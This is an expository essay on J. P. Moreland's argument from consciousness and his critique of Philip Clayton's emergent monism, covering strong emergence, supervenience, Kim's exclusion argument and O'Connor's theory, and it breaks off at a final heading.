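# J. P. Moreland's critique of emergentism and of Philip Clayton's emergent monism

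## Strong emergence and Clayton's emergent monism

Emergentism is a family of views on which some wholes have emergent properties, which depend on the whole's parts yet have some independence from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* places the idea between extreme dualism, which denies the dependence, and reductionism, which denies the independence. In the most debated case, the mind, emergentists hold that neurons and their states (the "base") give rise to thoughts and experiences that no description of neurons captures.

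Philip Clayton is an American philosopher and theologian who has long taught at Claremont. In *Mind and Emergence* (2004), he argues that evolution produced minds and that minds act on the brains they came from. J. P. Moreland, a philosopher at Biola, a Christian university, is a substance dualist, which means he thinks a person is or has an immaterial soul. In *Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2008), he argues that consciousness is evidence for God. He devotes a chapter to Clayton's view, which he ranks as the most plausible rival to his own. Both men are theists, so they disagree about what nature could produce by itself, not about whether God exists.

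### Weak and strong emergence

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the standard illustration, an imagined archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who can also perceive atoms. According to Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, this archangel could deduce how an ammonia molecule must be built, but not what the gas smells like.

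Suppose Broad's archangel starts from one nitrogen atom, three hydrogen atoms and the laws that govern them. He can work out how the atoms bond to form ammonia and, if chemistry is entirely mechanical, that the gas will dissolve in water. He can also calculate what the molecules do to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he can't calculate what ammonia smells like. He would have to smell it himself or ask someone who had. Broad concluded that a law connects this structure with this smell, and that only experience could reveal it. He called such laws "trans-ordinal" because they connect one level of nature with another.

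Ammonia's dissolving in water is then a case of weak emergence. No single atom dissolves, and chemists had to learn by experiment that ammonia does, but the atoms do all the causing and the archangel could have predicted the result. The smell is a candidate for strong emergence, which has two requirements. The property must not be deducible from complete knowledge of the base, and the smell is not. It must also have causal powers of its own, so that the smell, over and above the events in the nerves, makes somebody open a window. Broad's example supports only the claim about deduction. Someone could agree that the archangel couldn't deduce the smell and still think that the nerves alone move the hand, which Clayton's position requires him to deny.

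Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, holds that weak emergence is compatible with physicalism and that strong emergence is not. David Chalmers, in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), a chapter in a volume that Clayton co-edited, warned that people use the word "emergence" for both ideas and need to keep them apart.

Clayton (2000), in *Neuroscience, the Person, and God*, took a formal definition from the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann. A property F of a system is emergent if (a) there is a law that all systems with this microstructure have F, but (b) nobody could deduce F, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of the components' basic properties. Ammonia's smell meets this definition, but Clayton says conductivity and elasticity do not, because physicists can state precisely, from the bottom up, the conditions under which they occur. He also adopted a requirement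 from Timothy O'Connor, another emergentist, that the property directly influence how the system's parts behave.

### Against physicalism and against souls

Clayton understands reductive physicalism as the belief that physics will eventually supply every adequate explanation. He objects that it leaves out the conscious agent. Leach's *Emergence and Transcendence in Philip Clayton* (2008) retells an illustration from *Mind and Emergence* in which Clayton decides, on reflection, to change the last sentence he wrote. That decision leads him to reread the paragraph and ask whether it is true. He experiences his deciding as what started this process, and a list of neural firings seems to leave it out.

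The illustration alone gives Clayton little support, because a physicalist who thinks that the decision is a brain event can agree that the decision was the cause. Clayton needs a reason to deny that the decision and the brain event are identical, and in the 2000 article he gives two. The first is that thoughts are about things, a feature that philosophers call intentionality. The second is that reference does not behave like causation. Light from the sun takes eight minutes to reach us, but a person can refer immediately to the sun, to the first instant of the universe, or to a business deal that never happened. The neuroscientist Michael Arbib objected that spanning gaps in space and time does not by itself make reference nonphysical. Clayton conceded this in a note and retreated to the vaguer claim that reference, taken as a whole, fits the logic of the mental better than the logic of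 physical explanation.

Clayton puts more weight on the felt quality of experience. Neuroscience describes people from the outside, but what it is like to see red is available only from the inside. He compares this to the limit in quantum physics on knowing a particle's position and momentum together, because in both cases the limit belongs to the subject matter and further research will not remove it.

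Even if that is right, Clayton still has to move from the need for several kinds of explanation to the existence of several kinds of property. He argues that the existence of these properties best explains the need. Donald Davidson had already rejected this inference. He agreed that no law or definition reduces mental concepts to physical ones, but held that every mental event is a physical event. Clayton discusses Davidson but does not claim to refute him. He calls his own view a wager that neuroscience will never be sufficient to explain a person.

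Clayton argues more briefly against souls. He thinks others have already shown that dualism is untenable, and he does not repeat their arguments. His own reasons mostly concern method. He argues that if the soul lay forever beyond natural science, we could learn nothing about thought from brain research, yet we plainly learn a good deal. He cites the patient D. B., who had lost part of his visual cortex and could not see objects in one region of his visual field, yet guessed what they were with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Clayton also believes that a soul that moved matter would make science impossible, because it would cause physical change without expending physical energy. According to Leach, Clayton grants that the correlations between brain states and conscious states do not strictly disprove dualism. He rejects the soul mainly to keep the study of persons in contact with neuroscience.

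### One kind of stuff, many levels

Clayton calls the resulting view emergentist monism, a term he worked out in conversation with the theologian and biochemist Arthur Peacocke. The view is monist because it holds that only one kind of thing exists, and that rocks, computers and persons all consist of some material or other. Clayton rejects the word "physicalist" because he denies that physics gives a complete description of that material. In *Emergence from Physics to Theology*, Clayton (2006) writes that physics is necessary but not sufficient for explaining the mind.

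Clayton's emergent monism differs from dual-aspect monism, which holds that "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing the same thing. For Clayton, the mental appeared later than the physical and sits higher in a hierarchy. He also resists the charge that he is a property dualist, someone who recognises one kind of substance with two basic kinds of property. He recognises a great many kinds of property, and suggests the term "property pluralism" instead. Moreland therefore calls the position "pluralistic emergentist monism".

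Moreland reproduces five conditions from *Mind and Emergence* for something to count as a new level. L1 is the lower level, and L2 is the level that emerges from it.

1. Priority: L1 came first in natural history.
2. Dependence: without the states of L1, the qualities of L2 would not exist.
3. Complexity: L2 appears when L1 becomes complex enough, and in many cases one can identify the threshold.
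4. Limited prediction: knowledge of L1 sometimes allows one to predict that new qualities will emerge, but not their precise nature, the rules of their interaction, or the further levels they will produce.
5. Irreducibility: L2 does not reduce to L1 in any standard sense, whether causal, explanatory, metaphysical or ontological.

Smell fits the pattern. Nerve cells existed before any animal could smell, smells need nerve cells, and a single nerve cell is not enough to produce one. A physiologist who studied an animal's receptors might guess that it would sense something, but would not know what the sensation would be like. Clayton allows slightly more prediction than Broad, whose archangel could not predict that there would be any smell at all. If Clayton is right, the smell is also something other than the activity of the nerves.

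A defender of weak emergence could accept priority, dependence and complexity, and could attribute limited prediction to human ignorance. The two views differ over irreducibility, above all causal irreducibility, since a level that resists causal reduction has powers of its own. Clayton offers the five features as resemblances that most cases share, not as a strict definition. In *Species of Emergence*, Peterson (2006) lists seven usual marks of emergence, which largely overlap with Clayton's five. His list adds higher-order laws and the possibility that different bases carry the same property, as when two people feel the same pain with differently arranged neurons. It omits priority in natural history, the condition that ties Clayton's account to evolution.

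Clayton says that there must be at least three levels. With only two, matter and mind, his view would collapse into dualism or panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has some mental aspect. The upper figure of 28 comes from the Yale biophysicist Harold Morowitz, who counted that many emergences between the Big Bang and the present. The number matters to Clayton because he wants consciousness to be one more step in a long series, so that its arrival looks less like a miracle. The steps he names in the 2006 article include living cells, which form a level because they are already agents in a minimal sense, and creatures that act on a conception of themselves, which form a level he calls "semantic".

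How much this helps depends on whether the other steps are also cases of strong emergence. If most of the 28 resemble elasticity, listing them does not make a strongly emergent mind less surprising. Clayton came close to admitting this difficulty in 2000. He suggested that emergence might begin as low as chemistry, but added that one would need his broader theory to show that chemical phenomena are more than physical phenomena under another description. If so, chemistry cannot independently support the theory.

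### How a thought could move a neuron

Clayton uses supervenience to describe how mind and brain are connected. On the definition he quotes from Chalmers, B-properties supervene on A-properties if no two possible situations are identical in their A-properties but different in their B-properties. If minds supervene on brains in this sense, two people in exactly the same brain state are in the same mental state.

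Clayton then distinguishes two versions of supervenience, and warns that other writers use the labels differently. In "strong supervenience", the physical determines both the first appearance of the mental and everything it does afterwards. In "weak supervenience", which he defends, physical causes may determine that a mind appears, but they do not fully or solely determine its later mental life. The names can be confusing because weak supervenience goes together with strong emergence, since the mind has more to do when the physical base determines less.

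That looseness makes room for downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts. Clayton traces causation up from physical inputs to the mental level, from one thought to the next, and back down to new synaptic connections, speech and movement. For example, when a bottle of ammonia leaks, nerves fire and a woman notices the smell. The smell reminds her of the bottle under the sink, the memory prompts an intention to open the window, and her arm moves. On Clayton's view, no one could specify what her brain would do next without including these thoughts, whereas on strong supervenience they add nothing to neural events that would have moved her arm anyway.

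Clayton insists that no new energy enters the physical system, and he allows that "cause" here departs from its usual scientific meaning and needs a new theory. By 2004, in a passage Moreland quotes, he speculated that energy might be transformed into other forms, including "mental energy", which science does not yet understand well. This does not contradict his earlier claim, because transforming energy is different from adding it. But he now has to reconcile the transformation with physics, a problem the earlier version avoided.

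Clayton discusses the difficulties most candidly in *Emergence, Supervenience, and Personal Knowledge* (2003), a paper on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. One difficulty is redundancy, a problem that Jaegwon Kim made famous. If each mental event depends on a particular brain event, the brain event seems sufficient to cause whatever follows, leaving nothing for the mental event to cause. Clayton answers that the dependence holds between types of property, not between individual events. He adds that mental properties depend on the whole course of evolution that produced brains, as well as on the brain's current state. A follower of Kim might doubt that this history helps. Evolution may explain why some creatures make decisions, but the worry applies to every individual decision, and Clayton's answer does not remove it.

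The neurobiologist William Newsome raised a related point, asking for a full causal account in terms of earlier brain events. Clayton concedes that if this demand is fair, it is hard to understand how a mental event could start anything new in the brain. He considers where mental events might act on the brain, but quantum effects probably disappear well below the scale of brain chemistry, and chaos theory is still deterministic. He favours large-scale activity across many brain regions, which he notes neuroscientists do not yet understand. He therefore proposes a level at which to look for mental causation, but no mechanism. He thinks his view is worth holding despite these difficulties, and wagers that the theory that finally wins will keep a place for mental causes without making brain science irrelevant.

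### Shifts in Clayton's terms

Clayton's vocabulary changed between 2000 and 2006, which affects how one reads his critics. In 2000 his argument relied on "weak supervenience". In the 2003 paper he refers to this as a phrase he used in the past, and he distinguishes emergent properties from emergent powers. Properties without powers exist but do nothing, since all the "doing" happens at the physical level. *Mind and Emergence* distinguishes three kinds of emergence: emergence as only a manner of speaking, weak emergence and strong emergence. By 2006 there are four, because Clayton now divides both weak and strong emergence into a claim about knowledge and a claim about what exists. He defends the strong version of both claims.

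The use of Beckermann's definition also changed. In 2000 it defined emergence in general, but Shores's (2009) notes on a chapter Clayton published in 2006 give the same formula as a definition of weak emergence. If the notes are accurate, resistance to deduction is no longer enough for strong emergence, and causal power must distinguish it from weak emergence.

Moreland describes weak emergence as the view that emergent properties are epiphenomenal, meaning they cause nothing. This matches the powerless properties of the 2003 paper but is narrower than weak emergence in *Mind and Emergence*. According to Leach's summary of the book, weak emergentists accept that hunger or the desire for acceptance can affect how lower-level structures behave, and deny only that these are new types of cause. On this view, a fox's hunger does send it out hunting, but through the physical processes that make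 up the hunger. Readers who rely on Moreland's description will think the only alternative to strong emergence is a mind that does nothing. They will find the choice easier than Clayton did, because he regarded weak emergence as the default and "the position to beat".

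## Moreland's argument that emergent consciousness needs God to explain it

Moreland agrees with Clayton that the smell of ammonia is something over and above nerve activity. But he thinks that if nothing about the nerves would lead anyone to expect a smell, someone still has to explain why a smell occurs at all and why the same one occurs every time. His explanation is that God chose to connect the smell with the nerve activity.

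### The nine lines

Moreland calls this the argument from consciousness. In *Consciousness and the Existence of God* he presents it in three forms: as an inference to the best explanation, as a probability calculation, and as a deduction. The deduction, on page 37, runs roughly as follows.

1. Mental events exist and are not physical.
2. Particular types of mental event regularly accompany particular types of physical event.
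3. Something explains these correlations.
4. Explaining a thing by a person's intentions differs from explaining it by natural science.
5. The correlations have an explanation of one kind or the other.
6. Natural science does not explain them.
7. So they have a personal explanation.
8. If they have a personal explanation, it is God.
9. So God explains them.

Lines 7 and 9 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Moreland expects naturalists to attack lines 3 and 6. He repeated the nine lines in a chapter published in 2010.

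Moreland assumes line 1 and defends it only in passing, because the opponents he discusses in the book all grant it. He uses the story of Mary, a scientist blind from birth who knows every physical fact about vision. When she gains her sight, she learns what red looks like, so he concludes that the physical facts left something out. Someone who thinks that seeing red is just a process in the brain will reject line 1. On that view, there is no correlation between the experience and the brain process to explain, because they are the same thing. In an interview with the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2008), Moreland urged naturalists to adopt this view, though he added that he thinks it obviously false.

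Graham Oppy does take it in *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, a reply to the 2010 chapter. Oppy doubts that there are any qualia, the simple felt qualities that many philosophers attribute to experiences. He accepts that people taste Vegemite but says the tasting is a process in the nervous system. On his view, someone in Mary's position would learn no new fact and would gain at most an ability, such as picking out Vegemite by its taste. Clayton cannot give this reply, because he needs line 1 as much as Moreland does.

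Moreland himself weakens line 2, which otherwise looks hard to dispute. On page 88, arguing against another emergentist, he says that there is hard evidence of specific correlations only for fairly simple states, such as certain pains, and none for a state like thinking about the history of scepticism. If he is right, the argument works much better for smells and pains than for complicated thoughts.

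Line 4 depends on what Moreland calls personal explanation, which explains something by citing a person, an intention and the power to carry it out. On page 105 he explains the arrangement of a dinner table by saying that his wife laid it because friends were coming for Italian food. He does not need to know how she did it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that human intentions work through nerves and muscles, whereas God's would take effect directly, so explanations by human intention lend little support to explanations by God's. Moreland answers that people have a clear idea of an agent who acts freely, and that this idea includes no mechanism.

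Moreland admits that line 5 omits panpsychism. He says on page 49 that if the other premises hold, theists and panpsychists still have a dispute to settle, and he devotes a separate chapter to it.

### What a naturalist may believe in

The argument depends mostly on line 6, and Moreland prepares for it by describing naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, as having three parts. The first is a way of knowing, on which natural science is the only source of knowledge or by far the best one. The second is a history, which he calls the Grand Story, in which particles came together after the Big Bang according to physical law to form stars, then cells, then animals. The third is a list of what exists, which he thinks the first two parts dictate. He reasons that science has succeeded by explaining wholes as arrangements of parts, so a naturalist should list only the basic particles, their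 properties and their arrangements. This is strong naturalism, on which everything is physical.

The philosopher Frank Jackson's example of solidity shows how something gets onto the list. The atoms in a table form a lattice and repel the atoms in a cup, and a full description of the lattice and the forces entails that the cup will not sink through the table. People once thought a solid object was packed with matter at every point, but physicists found no such property and dropped the idea. Moreland thinks a naturalist must likewise either show that consciousness follows from the physical description or deny that it exists.

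He then ranks the kinds of emergence on page 21.

| Moreland's label | What appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence 0 | A feature one can deduce from the base | Fractal patterns |
| Emergence 1 | A structural property | Being water; solidity |
| Emergence 2a | A new simple property that causes nothing | Pain, if it has no effects |
| Emergence 2b | A new simple property with passive powers, which operate by law when something triggers them | Pain, if it makes people flinch |
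| Emergence 2c | A new simple property with active power, the power to start something that no earlier event caused | Free choice, on some theories |
| Emergence 3 | A new unified self with active power | The "I" |

Moreland allows naturalists only the first two kinds of emergence in the table. A simple property has no parts, so no rearrangement of particles could amount to one. Each later kind is harder for a naturalist to accept. A pain with no effects leaves physics complete, but if a pain moves an arm, some physical events have causes that physics omits. Active power is unlike any power that physicists describe, and a unified self is unlike anything assembled from separable pieces. Clayton's strong emergence requires at least 2b, because the smell must cause someone to open the window.

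Oppy rejects this picture of naturalism. For him, naturalism is the view that there are only natural causes, and it carries no further commitments. He knows that he watched his son play football yesterday, and this knowledge is no worse for not coming from science. He adds that thermodynamics does not explain things by combining parts. He also thinks Moreland has the order backwards, since a naturalist who gives science a special status usually does so after accepting the history. Every theory starts from some basic ingredients, and a naturalist who became convinced that there are qualia could count them among these.

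This objection succeeds against the definition. Moreland shows at most that strong naturalists should not believe in simple mental properties, and most of them already do not. Whether such properties could arise without God is a separate question, and the answer cannot depend on who counts as a naturalist. But a naturalist who adds qualia to the list must still explain why they accompany some arrangements of matter and not others.

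### Pressure, temperature and smell

Moreland uses the example of a gas to show what a good answer would look like (p. 140). When someone heats a sealed steel can, the pressure inside rises with the temperature. Under the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure P is proportional to the absolute temperature T if the volume V and the amount of gas n stay fixed (R is a constant). Moreland says that this correlation needs explaining and that the atomic model explains it.

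Suppose a molecule of mass m flies back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Each time it bounces off one wall, its momentum changes by 2mv, and it returns to that wall after a time 2L/v. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, which is mv²/L. Temperature measures the average energy of the molecules' motion, ½mv². So when the temperature doubles, mv² and the force on the wall also double, and anyone who understands the model can see that the pressure must rise.

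Moreland says that nothing plays this part for brain and mind. A neuroscientist might discover exactly which pattern of firing accompanies the smell of ammonia, and every other smell, but would still have only a list of pairings and no reason for any of them. In a shorter restatement, Scriptorium Daily's *The Argument from Consciousness*, he adds that the brain is a collection of cells like the body's other organs, so it is odd that only the brain should produce experience.

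The comparison is fair, but much of its persuasiveness depends on line 1. The atomic model works because temperature in a gas just is the motion of molecules. Accepting line 1 rules out saying the same about smells, which leaves two different things and a law connecting them. Moreland comes close to this point on page 67, where he says that molecular motion never explained warmth as people feel it; philosophers moved the feeling into the mind and called the motion "heat".

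John Searle, who held that brains produce consciousness much as stomachs digest food, replied that scientists already accept laws of this kind. The inverse square law states how strongly two bodies attract each other without showing why they must. Moreland answers that the law only describes gravity, and that Newton explained gravity itself by the activity of the Spirit of God. The difficulty remains, because explanations in physics have to end somewhere, and the law they end with will be a brute fact. Jaegwon Kim, whom Moreland quotes on page 48, gives a better reason for unease. Basic laws ought to be fairly simple, and a law connecting a smell with a brain state would have to mention billions of particles.

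Moreland defends line 3 mainly by arguing that calling the link a brute fact is ad hoc when theism offers an explanation. He also says that calling it a brute fact begs the question. Oppy replies that only an argument can beg a question, and that a theory cannot do so merely by including something its rivals leave out.

The same issue arises in the version that uses probabilities. Let T be theism, N naturalism and C the existence of consciousness, and suppose that T and N are the only options. Then

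Pr(T given C) = Pr(T) × Pr(C given T) ÷ [Pr(T) × Pr(C given T) + Pr(N) × Pr(C given N)].

Suppose someone thinks theism has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that consciousness would be 90 percent likely if it were. If consciousness has a 0.1 percent chance under naturalism, its existence raises the probability of theism to about 99 percent. If it has a 50 percent chance, the probability of theism rises to only 17 percent. Moreland puts the chance of consciousness under naturalism close to zero. On page 34 he considers the objection that if the link between matter and consciousness is a brute fact, nobody can say what that chance is. One of his replies is that a property's sudden appearance is not a process, so no law could govern it, and a Toyota might as easily appear. But a law can take the form "whenever matter has a certain structure, it has a certain property." Emergentists believe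 in such laws, and Moreland does not show that they are impossible.

Clayton gives evolution a large part in his account, but Moreland thinks it cannot explain why there are any conscious states. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If two animals back away from ammonia equally fast, but one smells it while the other merely reacts, they will leave equally many offspring. Moreland concludes that organisms are "black boxes" for evolution. He grants that once conscious states exist and affect behaviour, selection can favour some over others.

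Moreland is right that selection can act only on traits that already exist. But the story of the two animals shows less than it seems to, because it assumes that an animal without experience could do everything a conscious one does. If smells have powers of their own, as Clayton believes, removing the smell might slow the animal down. Selection would then help to explain why conscious animals became common, though the first appearance of a smell would remain unexplained.

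### Could the link have been different?

Moreland needs the link between brain and mind to be contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. If ammonia's effect on the nerves had to produce the smell it does, God would have had nothing to choose. Moreland supports contingency with two thought experiments, zombies and inverted qualia. A zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. In a case of inverted qualia, a physical duplicate of someone who sees red has the experience that other people call seeing green. If such creatures are possible, the physical facts do not determine which experiences occur, or whether any do.

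Moreland holds that a world without mental causes is possible, but that ours is not that world (p. 105). This answers the possible objection that if a zombie can function without consciousness, consciousness must do nothing in us either. His zombies show only that the connection between the physical and consciousness could have been absent.

Timothy O'Connor, a Christian theist, offers the theory that most directly denies this contingency. He holds that a property's powers are part of what it is. Negative charge, for example, would not be negative charge if it did not repel other negative charges. In the same way, he thinks, basic particles have by nature a tendency to produce experience, which takes effect only when enough of them are arranged in the right way. On this theory a smell follows from what matter is like, even though nobody could have predicted it. O'Connor agrees with Moreland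 that if the link were contingent, only God's choice and steady intention could explain why it exists and holds constantly.

Moreland replies that zombies and inverted qualia show that the link is contingent, and that O'Connor merely denies this. He adds on page 82 that particles with a built-in tendency towards experience belong to panpsychism, not naturalism. Even if that label is right, it does not support line 5, because if the nature of the particles explains the smell, the smell has an explanation that is neither a person's intention nor the kind of science Moreland describes.

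Johnson (2014), in *In Defense of Emergent Individuals*, defends O'Connor on both points. He accepts the label "weak panpsychism" as harmless and says that if naturalism excludes such a theory, "so much the worse for naturalism". He also questions whether conceiving of something shows that it is possible. In one of the *Star Trek* films, an engineer trades away the formula for transparent aluminium. Viewers can follow the scene easily without knowing whether such a metal is possible, or even whether they have really conceived of one. Oppy goes further and says that, on the best theory of possibility, zombies are impossible if people do in fact have qualia.

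The thought experiments therefore persuade mainly those who already find the link contingent. Johnson also concedes a kind of contingency. He points out that on O'Connor's theory the tendencies may work by chance, so two worlds with the same physics and the same laws could differ in their experiences. This does not obviously call for a choice by God, because the particles' tendencies would still explain why experiences follow a regular pattern.

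Johnson also complains that Moreland misreads O'Connor's theory. O'Connor believes that new individuals emerge as well as new properties, so a person is one thing and not merely a collection of particles. Moreland takes this to mean that the particles first produce a conscious state, which then produces the person who has it. He objects that the first conscious state would belong to nobody, and that each later state would produce another new person. Johnson agrees that this would be a serious problem if O'Connor believed it. But O'Connor and his co-author Jonathan Jacobs hold that a property cannot exist without something that has it, so no conscious state could come before its owner. On their theory, the particles produce the person, who has the new properties from the start. Moreland acknowledges on page 81 that he may have misunderstood, and Johnson's reading fits the theory better on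 this point.

### What God's choice explains

Even if the link is contingent and science cannot explain it, it is unclear how much God's choice would add. The explanation in the dinner example works because we know what hosts want. God might likewise want creatures who feel and think, and might make injury hurt so that they avoid it. Moreland also suggests (p. 104) that complex minds go with complex brains because a mind capable of fine distinctions would be wasted on a body too crude to act on them.

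None of this explains why ammonia has its particular smell. If God had swapped the smells of ammonia and bleach, both would still have warned people off. Moreland concedes on page 66 that theists cannot predict which mental states God will attach to which physical ones. On page 102 he answers the question of why God would give souls to rats and not to worms by saying that God wanted to, just as Moreland himself wanted a yellow dining room and not a yellow bathroom. His account therefore still leaves the individual pairings of mental and physical states resting on a brute fact, which is now God's decision rather than a law.

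Moreland accepts that explanation stops there. On page 132 he says that it is generally bad to end with a contingent brute fact, but he makes an exception for free acts. Moving the brute fact has one advantage, because a single intention could account for thousands of pairings and their constancy, whereas an emergentist may need thousands of separate laws. However, it leaves God's own consciousness unexplained.

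Moreland uses an analogy about a typewriter to defend the idea that God's consciousness needs no source. If everyone who lends a typewriter first had to borrow it, nobody would ever have one to lend, so someone must own one. In the same way, he says, creatures receive consciousness from God, who simply has it. The analogy works only if consciousness can come only from something that already has it. Clayton and other emergentists deny this, so the analogy cannot count against them.

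Oppy thinks theism adds far more complexity than its explanatory benefit justifies. Moreland's kind of theism posits two kinds of reality, two kinds of cause and two parts to every human being, and its defenders must then explain how these interact. Oppy finds it no easier to see how a process outside space could be a thought than how a neural process could be one. His case is strongest for his own naturalism, which has no qualia. He also says that a naturalism with qualia is much better than theism, but he does not argue for this, though this comparison matters most for an emergentist.

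In the 2010 chapter, Moreland complained that Oppy had dismissed too briefly the idea that several arguments for God could support one another. Oppy replies that someone with good independent reasons for theism might reasonably remain a theist after considering consciousness. In that case, those reasons would outweigh the evidence of consciousness, which Oppy thinks favours naturalism when taken alone.

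## Moreland's objections to Clayton

Moreland devotes chapter 7 of *Consciousness and the Existence of God* to Clayton and spends much of it arguing that emergent monism is not a proper form of naturalism. This need not trouble Clayton, since he believes in God. Moreland's more serious objections are that emergence explains nothing and that it leaves the mind with no causal role. Clayton does not appear to have answered the chapter in print, so readers have to infer his replies from papers he wrote for other purposes, mostly before Moreland's book.

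### Does emergence explain anything?

Clayton says that a new level appears once the level below becomes sufficiently complex. Moreland asks how complex that is. If nobody could deduce the smell of ammonia from the nerves, nobody can say beforehand which arrangement of nerves will produce it. We have to wait for the smell, look at what the nerves were doing, and call that "sufficient". Moreland concludes that the term only labels whatever complexity was present when the property appeared (p. 141).

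Moreland is right that the phrase does not explain the smell, but a threshold that people discover afterwards can still be informative. In 1911 physicists found that mercury loses its electrical resistance about four degrees above absolute zero. They could not explain this for decades, but they could predict how the next sample would behave. An emergentist might hope to find a similar threshold for consciousness.

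Clayton has not specified which physical conditions are sufficient for consciousness. He comes closest in his account of life. In his 2006 article, he reports that he and the biologist Stuart Kauffman identified five necessary conditions for a minimal agent, which probably only living things such as single cells meet. A biologist can check whether a cell meets these conditions, but they concern how it is organised and what it does, not whether it feels anything. Clayton also mentions that the brain has some 10¹⁴ neural connections, but he does not say how many would be enough for consciousness. Moreland's theory has the same gap, since people can learn which brain states God has paired with smells only when someone experiences those smells.

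Clayton also hopes that many levels of emergence will make consciousness look less odd. According to Moreland, Clayton even accepts that if consciousness were the only clear case of emergence, it would favour dualism and a theistic explanation. Moreland replies that extra levels make matters worse. People may get used to novelty without being able to explain it, and if each of 28 steps adds something that the previous step cannot account for, there are 28 mysteries instead of one.

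This is correct about explanation but less so about probability. If nature had already produced twenty strongly emergent properties, it would be unreasonable to give consciousness almost no chance of appearing under naturalism, as Moreland does. He could answer that God produced the other twenty as well, and their number alone would not settle whether God did.

Clayton's larger difficulty is finding cases of strong emergence other than consciousness. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023), Chalmers expects consciousness to be the only example in nature. If so, Clayton is left with the single case that he admits would favour dualism. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the physics, Hu thinks philosophers should concentrate on better-defined phenomena, such as those in condensed matter, and McLeish proposes biological physics as a testing ground for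 strong emergence and downward causation. Such cases would help Clayton only if they turned out to be strongly emergent.

### Is there any evidence for it?

Moreland says there is no scientific evidence for genuinely emergent properties. He argues that if complete knowledge of the base implies nothing about the emergent property, studying the base cannot show that the property came from it. He accuses Clayton of inferring that complex brains produced minds merely because minds came afterwards.

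This confuses deducing a law with learning one. Broad's archangel cannot deduce the law that connects ammonia with its smell, but a person can learn it by smelling ammonia. Experimenters can also change either thoughts or brain activity and observe the other, so the evidence is not limited to seeing one thing follow another. Clayton describes an experiment in which J. M. Tormos and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the scalps of fourteen right-handed people. When the subjects deliberately thought sad thoughts, motor responses increased in the left hemisphere, and happy thoughts had the same effect in the right. Such evidence supports a regular connection between thoughts and brain activity, whether or not anyone could have deduced it.

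Moreland takes a better argument from Kim. The same correlations would appear if thoughts were identical with brain events, if they were by-products of brain events with no effects of their own, or if they belonged to a soul that interacts with the brain. So the experiments are evidence that thoughts and brain events are connected, but not that the connection is emergence. The argument counts equally against using the experiments as evidence for souls, and Moreland describes his own view as "empirically equivalent" to Clayton's (p. 154).

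Both views differ from physicalism in a way that is testable in principle. Chalmers, according to the same 2023 account, thought that strong emergence would require new physics. If a thought has powers of its own, some neuron in the brain should behave differently from how physics alone would make it behave, but nobody has found such a neuron. Clayton's claim therefore has scientific content, contrary to what Moreland suggests, but his evidence so far does not support the part that distinguishes it from physicalism.

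### Kim's argument against downward causation

The absence of such a neuron matters more once one considers Kim's argument, which threatens the causal power that makes strong emergence strong. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets it out in three premises:

1. Supervenience: every mental event has a physical base, and there is no mental difference without a physical difference.
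2. Causal closure: every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Exclusion: a physical event that already has a sufficient physical cause does not have a separate mental cause as well, barring systematic double causation.

Suppose a woman smells ammonia, decides to open the window and moves her arm. Her decision, M, has a base in her brain, P. The movement of her arm, P\*, is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably P. By exclusion, M cannot also cause P\* unless M and P are the same event. Kim concludes that mental states can have effects only if they are physically reducible. Clayton cannot accept this, since irreducibility is one of his conditions for a new level.

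Clayton denies closure in *Mind and Emergence*, and without closure this form of the argument fails. Moreland thinks Clayton has missed the point, because the problem comes from the hierarchy of levels itself and not from a reductive picture of science. One version of the argument supports Moreland, since it does not use closure as a premise. If P guarantees M, and M guarantees P\*, then P guarantees P\*, and the decision only transmits what the brain state had already determined.

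Clayton could reply that the brain state does not completely settle the decision, which fits what he calls weak supervenience. But he would then have to give up the definition of supervenience he quotes from Chalmers, on which the brain state does settle it.

James Haag made a similar point before Moreland. In *Between Physicalism and Mentalism* (2006), he argued that Clayton's use of supervenience was redundant and caused trouble for mental causation, and he preferred a theory that builds up from physics. Clayton replied in the same journal issue that such a theory would make the trouble worse, because physicalists who hold that all causes are ultimately microphysical usually end up denying that mental causes are finally real. His reply explains why he resists causal closure, but it doesn't explain how a decision moves an arm.

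Other philosophers object that Kim's argument proves too much. *Mental causation in a physical world* (2023) cites Bontly's complaint that it would deny causal power to everything except fundamental particles, so that even hearts would not pump blood. The heart example is easy to answer because a heart's pumping just is many particles moving together, but Clayton cannot say this about thoughts. The 2023 paper proposes instead that groups of neurons influence their own parts through feedback. If the feedback signals are physical, however, they show how a brain can regulate itself but leave open whether thoughts have any effect of their own.

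Moreland believes that souls avoid the problem. A soul has no separable parts, so it has no lower level to act "down" on. This answers the version of the problem about levels, but not the one about closure. If the arm's movement already has a sufficient physical cause, a soul is as superfluous as an emergent property, so Moreland must reject closure too.

### What holds a person together

Moreland also argues that Clayton's theory cannot account for the unity of the wholes it describes. He distinguishes external relations from internal ones. Bricks in a pile are externally related, so each would be the same brick if removed. Internal relations help make their parts what they are, so a part cannot be separated and remain the same. Clayton says that a new kind of relatedness produces a new, integrated whole. Moreland thinks that this requires internal relations and that the processes Clayton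 appeals to only rearrange separable parts. He says an integrated whole needs a substance, which is a thing with a unity and powers of its own.

The argument assumes that rearranging parts can yield only another arrangement. O'Connor and Jacobs deny this, since they think particles can produce a new individual. As Johnson explains their theory, the individual has the particles as parts but also has its own identity and fundamental properties. The arrangement of the particles triggers the individual's existence, but the individual is more than that arrangement.

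Clayton could adopt this theory, but it would commit him to an individual with its own identity, which is much closer to a substance than he wants. He prefers to say that only properties emerge, not things. His own writing suggests an alternative, since in 2006 he recommended internal relations over substances because substances can relate to each other only externally. But he was discussing how God relates to the world, and he would still have to explain how neurons come to stand in internal relations.

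### A God who did not emerge

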